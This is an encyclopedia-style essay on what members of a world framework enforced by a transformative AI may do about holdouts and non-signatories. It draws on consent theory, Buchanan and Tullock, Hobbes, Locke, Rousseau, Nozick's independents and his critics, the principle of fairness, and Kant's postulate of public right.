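# Holdouts and non-signatories to a framework enforced by transformative AI

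## What it means to refuse an AI-enforced framework

An AI-enforced framework is a small set of basic rules for the whole world, enforced by an AI so powerful that nobody can break them. The rules might forbid attacks on others, weapons of mass destruction, and unsupervised training of powerful AI, and allow nearly everything else. A holdout is a person, community or state that refuses to join after others have accepted. Since the enforcer could override any refusal, the open question is what the others may morally and legally do about holdouts, and whether any of it is compatible with consent.

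No framework today is enforced by transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI could let people make commitments that last indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret them". It also describes how a country or coalition far stronger than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government with a constitution that lasts for an extremely long time. A state that declines an ordinary treaty can often join ten years later, or see the treaty fail, but a state that refuses an AI-enforced framework may never be able to do either.

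Somebody also has to control the enforcer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026; superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person) warns that companies could direct their AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others, and that authoritarian governments could use such agents to stifle dissent. It also warns that rules adapted by AI agents in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires and would amount to arbitrary power. So a person might accept every current rule and still refuse the framework because of who controls the enforcer or because the rules might change. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always presumed that governors and governed have comparable intellect. If that presumption fails, people will struggle to judge whether the enforcer is keeping to the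 framework's terms.

One response is to limit the framework to a few rules. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, warns against aiming at any narrow conception of an ideal society and favours a society with the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer itself later. A short list of rules fits that advice better than a long one, but someone who rejects the enforcer itself would still object to even a short one.

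### Who refuses

A holdout may be a hermit, a religious settlement or a government. The usual legal term for a state that a treaty does not bind is "non-party", whether the state never joined or has withdrawn. "Non-signatory" is the looser everyday word. A government's refusal is weak evidence of what its people want. Some of them may want the protection the rules would give, and a state that accepts will contain people who would have refused.

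What refusal means also depends on a person's history with the framework. Someone who joined and later withdrew had made a promise, unlike someone who never joined, so the dispute is over whether joining included a right to leave. People born after the founding have neither promised nor refused, because nobody asked them, and a framework that lasted long enough would eventually govern only such people.

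Holdouts also differ in motive. A strategic holdout would join on some terms and is refusing in order to get better ones, while a principled holdout objects to the framework itself and would refuse on any terms.

### The price of the last consent

Suppose a project worth 100 needs the consent of ten people and costs each of them 5, leaving a surplus of 50 after total costs of 50. Nine people accept 5 each to cover their losses, so the organisers have promised 45 and have 55 left. The project can't go ahead without the tenth person, who can therefore demand up to 55, which is 5 for the loss and 50 for the entire surplus. The organisers have reason to pay even 54, because they would still come out ahead by 1.

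Everyone can work this out beforehand and would rather be tenth. If all ten wait and ask for 55, their demands total 550 for a project worth 100.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this kind of bargaining in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When a decision needs everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth the group's entire gain, and each has a reason to conceal how much they want the deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought rational parties would eventually agree, but only after wasting time and resources on haggling, and that the waste would grow with the size of the group.

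Their remedy is to require less than unanimity. They cite towns where the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, since he may not find enough neighbours to block the exception with him. Similarly, if any nine consents suffice in the numerical example, then once eight people have settled, either of the remaining two can give the ninth, and each can undercut the other until the price falls close to 5.

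That ends the haggling, but the remaining person loses 5 without having agreed to anything. In his discussion of "independents", Robert Nozick considers whether paying that person the 5 anyway would put things right.

Buchanan and Tullock also argue that near-unanimity is least practical in communities with sharp internal differences, because bargaining is so difficult there. Yet members of these communities have the most reason to insist on it, because they fear what the majority might do to them. Humanity as a whole is surely such a community. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people can move to another jurisdiction, so a bad collective decision can do them no more harm than moving would. A worldwide framework removes that limit because it leaves them no other jurisdiction to move to.

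An AI enforcer that no one can resist also changes the bargaining. If the rules work without a holdout's consent, the holdout can't demand concessions in exchange for agreeing. Strategic holdouts, who refuse in order to get better terms, therefore lose their leverage. Principled holdouts lose the protection that this leverage gave them too, and are left with only a moral claim.

Payment does not answer a principled objection, such as that of a pacifist who will not be party to any coercive authority or a community convinced that no machine should hold such power. The founders may well owe these holdouts something for their losses, but offering 5,500 would no more win their agreement than offering 55. In practice, principled holdouts are hard to identify because a strategic holdout does best by sounding like one. If the founders exempt everyone who pleads conscience, they will reward people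 who are pretending, but if they treat every plea as a bluff, they will override sincere people. Requiring exempted parties to give up something substantial, such as the framework's benefits, would discourage some of the bluffers, but sincere objectors would bear the same loss.

### Four treatments

Suppose a state refuses the framework, and the rule it minds most is the one on AI training. The others have four broad options.

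- They can leave it alone. It trains what it likes and they live with the risk.
- They can prohibit and compensate, which means stopping the dangerous training, paying for what the state loses by that, and otherwise leaving it outside the rules.
- They can quarantine it, by cutting off the movement of chips, data, goods or people across its borders so that harm stays inside. The state does not become a member.
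- They can include it by force, and subject it to the whole framework against its will.

These measures have no clear order from mild to harsh. A quarantine lets a state keep governing itself, but a country that depends on trade might prefer forced membership in a framework with only three rules. The principle of least restrictive means allows a limit on liberty only if no milder measure would achieve the same aim, so applying it requires judging what the particular holdout stands to lose.

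That principle ought to be stricter for a very capable enforcer. A weak authority can argue that it needs broad control because it cannot catch the dangerous act itself, but an enforcer that can halt a single training run anywhere on earth cannot use that argument to justify taking over the rest of a state's affairs. It might still have to monitor a great deal to find that run, and many holdouts would object to the surveillance more than to the ban.

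### Kinds of consent

Actual consent is agreement that a person actually gives, in words or by conduct. It seems to justify authority straightforwardly because it works much like a promise, but very few people have given it to the state they live in. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and notes that attempts to widen the concept of consent have seemed untrue to the idea of willing agreement.

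Tacit consent is agreement that others may infer from silence or inaction, as when a chairman asks for objections to a meeting date and nobody speaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) lists the philosopher A. John Simmons's strict conditions for it: everyone must understand that the act or omission counts as consent, it must be clear how and when to perform it, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be prohibitive. David Hume illustrated the last condition by comparing the resident of a state to a man carried onto a ship against his will. The man can only obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea, so staying on board does not show that he consents. Hume's comparison is not decisive, because people do bind themselves under pressure. A combatant who promises to lay down his arms to save his life has still made a promise. However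 that dispute is resolved, tacit consent cannot be attributed to holdouts who have said no, because it is a way of interpreting people who have not spoken.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on it when they treat a patient in a coma as he would have chosen. A holdout is awake and has already refused, so to apply the idea, the founders must ask what some more reasonable version of him would accept, and that answer is only weakly connected to his actual will. Under David Estlund's account of normative consent, an actual refusal to accept authority is void when refusing is wrong.

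Functionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that a state may rule without consent if its rule is necessary for ends so urgent that morality demands them. If consent were required, those ends might be "held hostage to the whims of a capricious few". Simmons objects that if one state annexed another's territory and then governed the inhabitants justly, securing every urgent end, most people would still feel that it had no right to do so. Functionalists can answer that people feel this way because real annexing states invariably treat the annexed population badly. That answer works less well for an AI enforcer that, by assumption, would keep to a few fair rules. If annexation still seems wrong in that case, something other than bad treatment must make it wrong. Simmons thinks it is the lack of consent, and adds that it is not obviously unreasonable to prefer solitude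 and independence to cooperation.

### Three early answers

Any way of treating a holdout has to be tested with the same three questions: what do the others impose, on what grounds, and what remains of the holdout's consent? Political philosophers faced these questions long before AI, because every theory that bases the state on agreement has to account for what happens to people who do not agree.

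In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a man who dissents when a majority chooses a sovereign must still accept the choice. If he joined the assembly voluntarily, he tacitly agreed to abide by its decision, and protesting breaks that agreement. Even if he never joined or was never asked, he must submit or "be left in the condition of war he was in before", where anyone may kill him without injustice.

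Only the first of those arguments appeals to consent. The second holds that the dissenter and the commonwealth share no law. If that means killing the outsider doesn't wrong him, then his fighting back shouldn't wrong anyone either. Between rough equals, this mutual danger gives both sides a motive to come to terms. When no one can resist the enforcer, only the outsider is in danger, and giving him a choice between submission and war amounts to ordering him to submit. Submitting gives him no guarantee either, because Hobbes's sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects and so can never breach one.

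John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the opposite premise, that no one can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Any number of people may still unite, because "it injures not the freedom of the rest", who keep the liberty of the state of nature. Once people have joined, the majority decides for them, because illness, business and differing opinions make unanimous consent "next to impossible ever to be had".

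Locke leaves holdouts their liberty, but they remain under the law of nature, which everyone has the power to enforce, so members may stop an outsider who attacks them. A ban on attacks therefore needs no consent from the holdout. A ban on training AI is harder to justify on these grounds, because it stops people who have attacked no one and may never do so. It also takes away a freedom that outsiders had before the founding, and Locke allowed people to found a community because doing so takes nothing from the rest. He also warned founders against placing everyone except the ruler under law, which he compared to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safety "to be devoured by lions".

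Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to combine freedom for the dissenter with authority over the territory. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he says the social compact is the one law that by its nature needs unanimous consent. Those who oppose it do not invalidate it, but are left out of it and become "foreigners among citizens". So far Rousseau agrees with Locke, but he adds that once the state exists, "residence constitutes consent", so a dissenter who stays becomes a subject.

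Rousseau held that living in a state counts as consent only if the state is free, because elsewhere family, property, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep a man in a country against his will. Locke also assumed that people could leave, and observed that dissatisfied groups had founded new commonwealths "as long as there was room enough". A framework that covers the whole earth leaves nowhere else to go, so on Rousseau's terms a holdout who lives under it has not consented by staying.

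## Nozick's independents

Locke let holdouts keep the liberty of the state of nature, which includes a right to punish anyone who wrongs them. This becomes a problem when a holdout uses that right against a neighbour who has joined. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known attempt to say what the members may do about him. Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, was answering individualist anarchists, who hold that every state violates rights because it punishes people for enforcing their own rights and makes some people pay to protect others.

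Nozick accepts most of the anarchists' premises. He agrees that people have rights that nobody may violate, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. He also agrees that no general social contract ever took place, and writes that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". But he tries to show that a state could arise by steps that violate nobody's rights, including the rights of those who refuse to join.

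### How one association comes to dominate

In the state of nature, people judge their own cases. They overrate the harm they have suffered and punish too heavily, which starts feuds that nobody can reliably end. A weak person cannot punish a strong one at all. So people form mutual-protection associations, but every member is always on call to defend the others, and one paranoid member can summon the rest whenever he likes. The associations therefore adopt procedures for finding out who is in the right, and entrepreneurs start to sell protection through policies similar to insurance.

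Eventually, two protection agencies reach different verdicts in a dispute between their clients. One agency may win every fight, and the loser's clients leave it. Each may win near its own headquarters, so clients move or switch agencies and a border forms. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree to obey a common court to avoid fighting. Nozick concludes that nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system for judging disputes. He thinks protection tends towards monopoly because the value of a client's protection depends on how strong other people's agencies are, so a weaker agency's protection loses value as more neighbours buy from a stronger one.

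The economist Murray Rothbard, the leading individualist anarchist of the time, thought Nozick's claim that competing protection agencies would become one system was bad economics. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty* republished by Mises Daily, he argues that agencies would choose arbitrators in advance because fighting is expensive and drives clients away, and that many agencies using many arbitrators would not form a single system. He cites the more than 23,000 professional arbitrators in the United States when he wrote, and the medieval fairs of Champagne, where the courts of merchants, nobles and the Church competed for centuries without any of them becoming dominant. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, agrees that Nozick moves too quickly from a network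 of agencies to a single federal one.

Rothbard may well be right about the market, but that matters less to a holdout than to an economist, because a league of agencies that jointly enforce the same rules has as much power over an outsider as a single agency would.

### What the association may forbid

Nozick then imagines a tiny group, perhaps only one person, who live among the clients but belong to no agency. He calls them independents. He suggests that this situation might have arisen in America if settlers had not forced native peoples off their land and some native people had declined to join the settlers' society. Independents decide for themselves whether someone has wronged them and punish whoever they think has.

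The clients could bar independents from their land, which would leave the association's territory full of holes. That wouldn't stop an independent who can strike across a boundary or arrive by helicopter. The clients could also wait and punish him only if he punishes the wrong person, but by then that person may be dead. So they want to stop him beforehand, and they need a right to do it.

On Nozick's view the association has only the rights that its clients held as individuals and transferred to it, however many clients it has. He therefore appeals to procedural rights, which a client living alone would also have and which concern how others determine a person's guilt. A person may resist punishment if the method used to judge him is unreliable or unfair, or if nobody has shown him that it is reliable and fair. A client may resist an independent who determines guilt by reading tea leaves,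 or hire an agency to resist for him. If the independent publishes his method and it is reliable and fair, the client must let him use it, though the client may still fight a particular verdict on the ground that he is innocent.

Small differences in reliability do not justify banning a method of judging guilt. Every method convicts some innocent people and frees some guilty ones, and sincere people weigh those errors differently. Nozick says people must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own and may forbid only far riskier ones.

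The case is harder when the client is guilty, as when the tea leaves happen to pick out a real thief. He seems to have no complaint about a punishment he deserves, so he has no right to pass to his agency. Nozick answers with a constraint on the punisher. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds, he may not do it until he has checked, from the best feasible position, that it does. The tea-leaf reader has not checked, so he acts impermissibly even though he doesn't violate the thief's rights, and others may punish him.

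Mack argues that this step fails on either reading of "impermissibly." If it only means that the tea-leaf reader behaves badly, it doesn't follow that anyone may use force against him, since people have a right to do many bad things. If it means that he violates a right, then Nozick has assumed the procedural right he was trying to establish. The objection seems correct, but the agency may still have a case for holding off a punisher while it investigates. It usually doesn't know whether its client is guilty, and delaying the punisher is a much milder step than punishing him afterwards for reaching the right verdict by luck.

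Everyone, including the independents, has this right to resist bad procedures. But exercising it means stopping other people from misusing the same right, and only the strongest party can do that to everybody. The dominant association therefore acts on its own opinion of which procedures are reliable, and nobody else can safely do the same. Nozick doesn't claim that might makes right, only that "might does make enforced prohibitions". He calls the association's position a *de facto* monopoly because it rests on strength and not on a special entitlement.

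The association's power therefore has two limits. It may not interfere when independents settle disputes among themselves by methods that both sides accept. It also may not stop people from founding or joining a rival agency merely because the rival might one day become dangerous.

Nozick explains the second limit with an example from war. Suppose a country is growing stronger, and neutral experts therefore put the chance that it will attack its neighbour within ten years at 5 per cent. The neighbour is not permitted to attack first. Suppose instead that the country has started a countdown on a device that has a 5 per cent chance of conquering the neighbour. The neighbour may then strike, although the probability is the same, because the country with the device has already decided to do wrong, while the growing country would still have to decide. Nozick holds to this even though waiting may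 leave the neighbour weaker when the attack comes. An independent may therefore gather strength, so long as what he is doing will cause no harm unless someone later decides to do wrong.

### Why the association must pay

Once the association has banned an independent's methods, he can no longer credibly threaten clients who wrong him, even though he might never have punished an innocent person. Nozick compares this to forbidding an epileptic to drive. The epileptic might never have had an accident, and nobody can tell in advance which epileptics will, so it seems unfair for him to bear the whole burden of keeping other people safe.

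Nozick's principle of compensation covers people "disadvantaged by being forbidden to do actions that only might harm others". Those who impose the ban for their own security must compensate them for that disadvantage, but not for any other loss it causes them. A manufacturer who must replace a dangerous process with a safer, less profitable one is worse off, but he is not disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, because other people also earn their living without endangering anyone. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, he would be disadvantaged and they would owe him compensation.

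The clients may have a right to forbid the risky act on condition that they pay compensation. Nozick therefore rejects as "too short" the dilemma that they either have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it.

That answer would justify too much if it let people do anything to anyone as long as they paid, and Nozick gives two reasons why it doesn't. One is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it afterwards, many people who were never attacked would still live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it.

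The other reason concerns the division of gains. In the earlier example, the organisers needed the tenth person's consent to get a surplus of 50. If they could impose the loss of 5 on him and pay him 5, they would keep the entire surplus. Nozick sees no reason why one side should get all the gains from an exchange, and the fairest way to divide them is to let the parties bargain. So paying the tenth person 5 doesn't put things right, at least where it is feasible to ask him first.

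Bans on risk are an exception, because the independent's restraint leaves the clients no better off than if he didn't exist. Nozick calls such exchanges unproductive and compares them to blackmail. A writer who agrees to leave someone's secret out of a book may charge for the royalties he loses, but not for that person's relief. Similarly, an independent may claim compensation for the disadvantage the ban causes him, but not the price that frightened clients would have paid him to stop. A strategic holdout therefore gets no compensation for his power to cause trouble.

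Rothbard ridicules this as a "drop dead" principle. Two bidders at an auction would each be better off if the other did not exist, and nobody thinks that makes their bidding illegitimate. But Nozick treats being better off without the other party only as a necessary condition for an unproductive exchange, and neither bidder is offering to stay away in exchange for payment.

### What the association owes

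Suppose the cheapest policy that protects someone against the association's clients costs 100 a year. Before the ban, an independent spent 70 a year on guards. He can now put that 70 toward the policy, so he needs another 30. If he can't find the 30 without hardship, the association must either give it to him or sell him the policy for 70.

More generally, the association owes the independent the price of the policy, minus what he would have spent protecting himself and whatever else he can spare without putting himself at a disadvantage. If the result is zero or less, it owes nothing. The figure of 30 is therefore right for only one kind of independent.

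| Independent | Money he spent on self-protection | Further money he can spare | Association owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired guards, nothing to spare | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Hired guards, a little to spare | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Stood guard himself, nothing to spare | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stood guard himself, rich | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The man who stood guard himself gets more compensation because he can't buy a policy with the hours he has saved, while the rich man gets none because he can easily afford one.

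An independent may refuse the policy, pay no fee and go without protection, but the ban on his own methods remains. If he accepts, the association protects him only against its own clients, so he must protect himself against other independents.

Before it pays any compensation, the association is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state. It has a monopoly on force, apart from immediate self-defence, but it protects only paying clients. Once it compensates the independents by protecting them too, it becomes a minimal state, which only prevents violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. (The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* recommends the same state as a framework in which people could try out different utopias.) The clients now pay for other people's protection, as the anarchists complained, but Nozick says this isn't redistribution because the clients owe the independents compensation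 for imposing the ban.

He also thinks he has answered the complaint about monopoly. The association claims no right that others lack, and it became dominant because people chose to buy its policies. As Mack points out, Nozick's minimal state does not even levy taxes. It charges its customers and leaves everyone else free to go without its protection.

It is less certain that the association would pay. Nozick assumes that people will generally do what they morally must, and admits he would be more confident if they also had an incentive. Mack observes that the monopoly has no competitors to keep its prices down and its standards up, and that Nozick provides no elections or constitution to do so instead.

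### The independent who wants to judge for himself

An independent might refuse even the best protection in the world because he wants to be the judge of his own rights. If he spent 70 on guards and has nothing to spare, the association still owes him 30, but that sum includes nothing for losing the power to judge for himself.

Nozick measures disadvantage against the normal situation, though he admits that he has no worked-out theory of it. Where nearly everyone has joined the association, it is normal to have someone else judge one's case, so it seems that an independent who can no longer judge his own is not disadvantaged and can claim nothing for the loss. His claim weakens as more of his neighbours join, which is an odd result for a theory that denies that numbers create rights.

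Rothbard thinks this case defeats Nozick's whole argument. If no sum of money could compensate even one fervent anarchist for the emergence of a state, then its emergence injured someone. Roy Childs, another anarchist critic, remarks that Nozick compensates people for losing the choice of other agencies by giving them the state itself. "Let me be the first to publicly reject this admittedly generous offer", he writes, and adds that he can't reject it. Strictly speaking, he can decline the protection, but he would still be subject to the ban.

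Nozick can reply that the principle of compensation, unlike ordinary compensation, doesn't require leaving the victim no worse off than before, so an inconsolable anarchist doesn't refute it. But he must then concede that the association knowingly leaves this man with a loss it won't make good, and that its only justification is its clients' right to be safe from his methods. The 30 settles a debt to him but doesn't replace his agreement.

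The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) explains why someone might care so much about being his own judge. Wolff argues that people have a duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for themselves what they ought to do. A state claims that they ought to obey simply because it commands, and an autonomous person can't accept that. Wolff thought the only government that avoided this conflict in principle was a direct democracy in which everyone agreed to every law.

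Nozick's association partly escapes this objection because it claims no right to obedience. It says only that it will defend its clients, as anyone may. An independent could comply with the ban as he would avoid a flooded road, without accepting anyone's authority over him. He would still judge for himself, but he couldn't act on his judgement.

Mack puts the difficulty in legal terms. A property rule bars others from taking or using a possession without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets them do so if they pay compensation. Nozick's book begins with rights that look like property rules, and when he later attacks redistributive taxation, he treats ownership as a right to decide. But in between, when he deals with the independents, he relies on liability rules, even though he says that a system of crossing boundaries and paying for it "embodies the use of persons as means".

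Mack argues that if liability rules are enough, the association could go further than Nozick wants. It could tax people without their consent and compensate them with protection, on the ground that bargaining with each of them is impractical when many will hold out for a free ride. The argument for letting the others prohibit and compensate would then also allow much of forced inclusion. Nozick would resist this, because he expressly distinguishes compensation for a ban on risk from ordinary payment for crossing a boundary. But he doesn't derive his principle of compensation from a more basic one, and he admits to leaving it "somewhat fuzzy", so it is hard to say how the two differ.

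### Whether risk is enough

Rothbard's main objection is that risk never justifies force, which he would allow only against someone engaged in an overt act of aggression. If fear of what people might do justifies stopping them, he sees no limit to the coercion that could follow. A government could ban alcohol because drinkers cause more accidents, and compensate them with free grape juice. It could lock up everyone in a group with a high crime rate, and compensate them with pleasant surroundings. He also argues that nobody can measure risk outside lotteries and roulette wheels.

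Nozick can answer the detention example with his rule about further decisions. Most people in a high-crime group have not decided to commit any crime, and locking them up for what they might decide later resembles attacking a country because it is growing. The alcohol example is harder for him because a drunk driver can cause an accident without deciding to do wrong, so he has to rely on the cost of compensation. If a ban would disadvantage drinkers more than it protected everyone else, the others would be unable or unwilling to compensate them, and so would not impose it. This prevents such a ban only if the people who want it also have to pay the compensation they honestly owe.

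Nozick and Rothbard are closer on the independents than Rothbard's language suggests. A tea-leaf reader who comes to punish an innocent client commits overt aggression, and in Rothbard's view the client may fight back. They disagree about whether others may ban tea-leaf reading in advance, and whether others may punish a tea-leaf reader who turned out to be right.

Rothbard also argues that nobody can know how much compensation is due, because only the person himself knows what something is worth to him, and he has reason to exaggerate if asked. This is a strong objection to any scheme that promises to leave victims as well off as before. It is weaker against the principle of compensation, because the association can look up the price of a policy. But the association would still have to decide how much an independent can spare "without disadvantage", which is a judgement about how he ought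 to live. It would also have a conflict of interest, since it has to pay the rest of the bill.

### Running the steps backwards

In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), Childs argues that the process Nozick describes would reverse. Suppose a new agency competes with a minimal state, copies its procedures exactly, and lets state officials sit in on its trials. The state can't call the agency riskier than itself, so it has no grounds to ban it. The agency also has no independents to compensate, so it can charge less. To compete on price, the state stops paying compensation and becomes an ultraminimal state again. Other agencies follow the first, more clients leave, and the former state ends up as one firm among many.

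Whether this would happen depends on the economics that Nozick and Rothbard dispute. The newcomer will never attract enough customers if they flock to the strongest protector, but it might if protection is more like arbitration. Childs's moral argument is harder to answer, because Nozick agrees that the association may not ban a rival whose methods are reliable, so under his theory people have no way to keep out such a rival, even if they dislike its aims.

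The theory therefore applies to a narrow class of holdouts. The association may suppress holdouts who intend to violate rights or are reckless about violating them, and owes them nothing. It must leave alone those whose methods are about as safe as its own. It may prohibit a holdout's methods and compensate the holdout only when those methods are too risky to tolerate but might never harm anyone.

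The independents also have to be few. Suppose 900 clients pay 100 each, and 100 independents are each entitled to 30 in compensation. The total is 3,000, or about 3.33 per client. With 500 clients and 500 independents, each client has to pay an extra 30, which raises the price of a policy from 100 to 130. Childs argues that each price rise would drive out more customers, whom the state would then have to compensate too. Nozick anticipated something like this, and replies that the association protects outsiders only against its own clients. As the number of outsiders grows, each of them is therefore unprotected against more potential attackers and has more reason to join.

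The number of independents affects the moral argument as well as the price. Nozick concedes that if two groups each believe their own procedures are reliable and the other's very dangerous, no procedure is likely to settle the dispute. He can give a definite answer about a lone tea-leaf reader partly because one person is in no position to dispute it.

### A state that might have been innocent

Even if every step of the argument is sound, it describes a history that never happened. Rothbard points out that the states whose origins are known began in violence and conquest, and concludes that Nozick has justified none of them. Mack, citing Jeffrey Paul, raises the converse problem. If a gang of plunderers seized control of a powerful army, sincerely reformed, and from then on only protected people's rights, its legitimacy would seem to depend mainly on its current behavior, and an innocent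 origin would add little.

Nozick was answering people who said that a state is inherently wrong, and to refute them he needed only one possible state that wronged nobody. The philosopher Ralf Bader also uses Nozick's story to argue that a state that grew by violating rights must shrink to what would have grown without the violations, just as a thief must restore holdings to what they would have been without the theft. Neither argument entitles an actual state to an actual holdout's consent. The fact that a state could have arisen without wronging him has as little to do with his will as the fact that a more reasonable version of him would have agreed to it.

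### Whether protection creates a debt

So far the question has been what the members owe the holdout. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested how the holdout might owe the members something without having agreed to anything. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), Hart argued that when people restrict their own liberty to run a joint enterprise by rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls later called this the principle of fairness. Nozick saw that the principle threatened his position. If it were true and others could enforce it, a group could set up a government and bind everyone who gained from it, without unanimous consent.

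Nozick argues against the principle of fairness by imagining a neighbourhood where some people find a public address system. They draw up a rota on which each of the 365 adults runs it for one day, playing records, reading the news and telling stories. One resident has occasionally enjoyed the broadcasts through an open window, and after 138 days his turn comes. Nozick thinks the resident plainly has no duty to take it, since he might prefer a day of his own to a year of broadcasts.

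Nozick then considers a stricter principle, which binds a person only if he gains more than he gives up by doing his share, and still finds it unacceptable. The resident might gain barely enough to make up for his day while his neighbours gain far more, or he might be holding out for a different programme that would suit him better. And nobody may throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment, even if the recipient has nothing better to spend the money on.

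The political theorist George Klosko replied that Nozick's examples work because the goods in them are trivial. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he concentrates on what he calls presumptive goods, which people need for an acceptable life whatever else they want. His main examples are national defence and public order. A person who receives such goods owes a share of the effort if they are worth the burden to him and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Someone might well rather go hiking than have a year of stories over a loudspeaker, but it is much harder to believe that he would rather live without defence against invasion, which nobody can supply for himself.

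A. John Simmons had argued that only people who willingly accept a benefit, rather than merely receive it, incur a debt of fairness. On that view, Klosko has shown that people need certain goods, but not that they have joined the enterprise that supplies them. Simmons's point is strongest for a principled holdout. A pacifist who believes that armies make everyone less safe sincerely rejects military defence and is not just trying to avoid paying for it. Klosko can presume that people want defence, but the presumption may be false for a particular person.

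A holdout who is protected against his will owes nothing for the protection that an association gives him as compensation for a ban. Charging him for the part it owed him would take that compensation back. He owes the remaining 70 only if he chooses to buy the policy.

He also gains from living among people who have given up their own dangerous methods. Klosko's argument has some force here, provided the holdout needs that security and could not have produced it alone. But on Hart's account he owes similar restraint in return, and a holdout under the ban already exercises it, willingly or not. It is hard to see why fairness would also require him to pay dues or accept rules unrelated to the danger. Even if he did owe more, Nozick would add that the members need a separate argument before they may collect it by force, because people can owe one another many things that nobody has a right to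 extract.

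## Kant's neighbour in the state of nature

Nozick's association has only the powers its clients could have used on their own. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Science of Right* (1797, now better known as the *Doctrine of Right*) that people who live side by side need an authority with powers none of them ever had, and that each may force the others to submit to such an authority.

Kant starts from a single innate right, freedom, which he defines as independence from being compelled by another person's will, so far as everyone else can have the same independence. Anyone who hinders that freedom does wrong, and force that stops him only removes the hindrance, so for Kant every right includes an authority to compel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that this authority covers only conduct that influences other people, directly or indirectly,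 so nobody may enforce a duty that a person owes only to himself.

Kant's state of nature may contain families, households and friendly neighbours, but it lacks public law and a court to decide what belongs to whom. People who have such law and a court live in what he calls a civil condition. His postulate of public right is that those who cannot avoid living beside others must leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition with them. Capps and Rivers (2024) stress in *The Postulate of Public Right* that people owe this duty to one another and may coerce one another to perform it. Kant thought the duty was hard to escape because the earth is a globe, so people cannot keep scattering without eventually meeting, as they could on an infinite plain.

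### Two farmers and a stream

Kant's reasons for leaving the state of nature are meant to hold even among thoroughly decent people, whereas Hobbes and Locke blamed its troubles largely on human failings such as fear and bias. Arthur Ripstein sorts Kant's reasons into three problems in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom* (2009). Two honest farmers on the same stream would face these problems if their valley had no government.

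**One person's will cannot bind another.** The upstream farmer digs a pond, fills it from the stream and announces that it is hers. If the downstream farmer snatched a bucket out of her hands, he would wrong her, because he would be interfering with her person. But she also says he has a duty to keep away from the pond while she is asleep in her house. He was free to drink there yesterday, and she is trying to impose this duty without asking him. Locke required people who take things from nature to leave enough for others. That would make the duty easier to bear, but it doesn't explain how she could impose it.

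For Kant, the farmer needs a law made in the name of all, her neighbour included, under which anyone may acquire a pond in the same way. Ripstein calls the will behind such a law "omnilateral". She still digs on her own initiative, but everyone has authorised her and everyone else to acquire ponds this way. Kant doesn't require her to get the neighbour's permission, because if every acquisition needed everyone's consent, nobody could use anything without first satisfying everybody else. Agreement from everyone except the neighbour wouldn't be enough either, since their will would still be one-sided in relation to him.

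A. John Simmons, who defends a Lockean view of property, argues that people often impose duties on others on their own. They make wills, register patents, occupy public tennis courts, and buy rare stamps that others were saving up for. Ripstein answers that wills, patents and public tennis courts already depend on public law, and that the stamp buyer creates no new duty, because other collectors already had a duty not to take the stamp when the dealer owned it. Ripstein seems right about the examples. A Lockean can still hold that the farmer's labour ties the pond to her person, so that taking the water wrongs her even without a law. Kant thought people believed this only because they imagined that land could owe something to whoever had worked on it. Anyone who finds Locke more convincing will think the farmers already have full property rights, and will see much less reason to force either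 of them into anything.

**Nobody has assurance.** Suppose the farmers somehow agree that she owns the pond and he owns the tank. He leaves her pond alone, but nothing guarantees that she will leave his tank alone. Kant holds that nobody has to leave another's possessions alone without a guarantee of the same treatment. Hobbes worried similarly that whoever keeps a bargain first may be taken advantage of, but Ripstein reads Kant as making a moral point. If the downstream farmer restrains himself while she remains free to empty his tank, he is arranging his life around her purposes. Even if she is kind and never touches it, he has his water only because of her kindness.

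A public enforcer solves this mainly by returning what people take from each other. This discourages theft because thieves then have little to gain, but the owner's assurance comes first from knowing that he will get his water back. The problem concerns things like land, water and promises, not the farmers' bodies, because each farmer may push away an attacker without waiting for any guarantee.

**Rights are indeterminate without a judge.** In spring the stream carries 100 barrels an hour. The farmers agree that she may take half, and write down "50". In August it carries only 60. She takes 50, as written, which leaves him 10. He says they agreed on half, so she may take only 30. Both are sincere. They could add a rule for dry months, but they might disagree about how to apply that too, and no list of rules can settle every question about its own application. Either could give way for the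 sake of peace, but then the water would go to whoever was more stubborn. They need a judge whose decision binds them both because they live under the law that appointed him, even though he can make mistakes.

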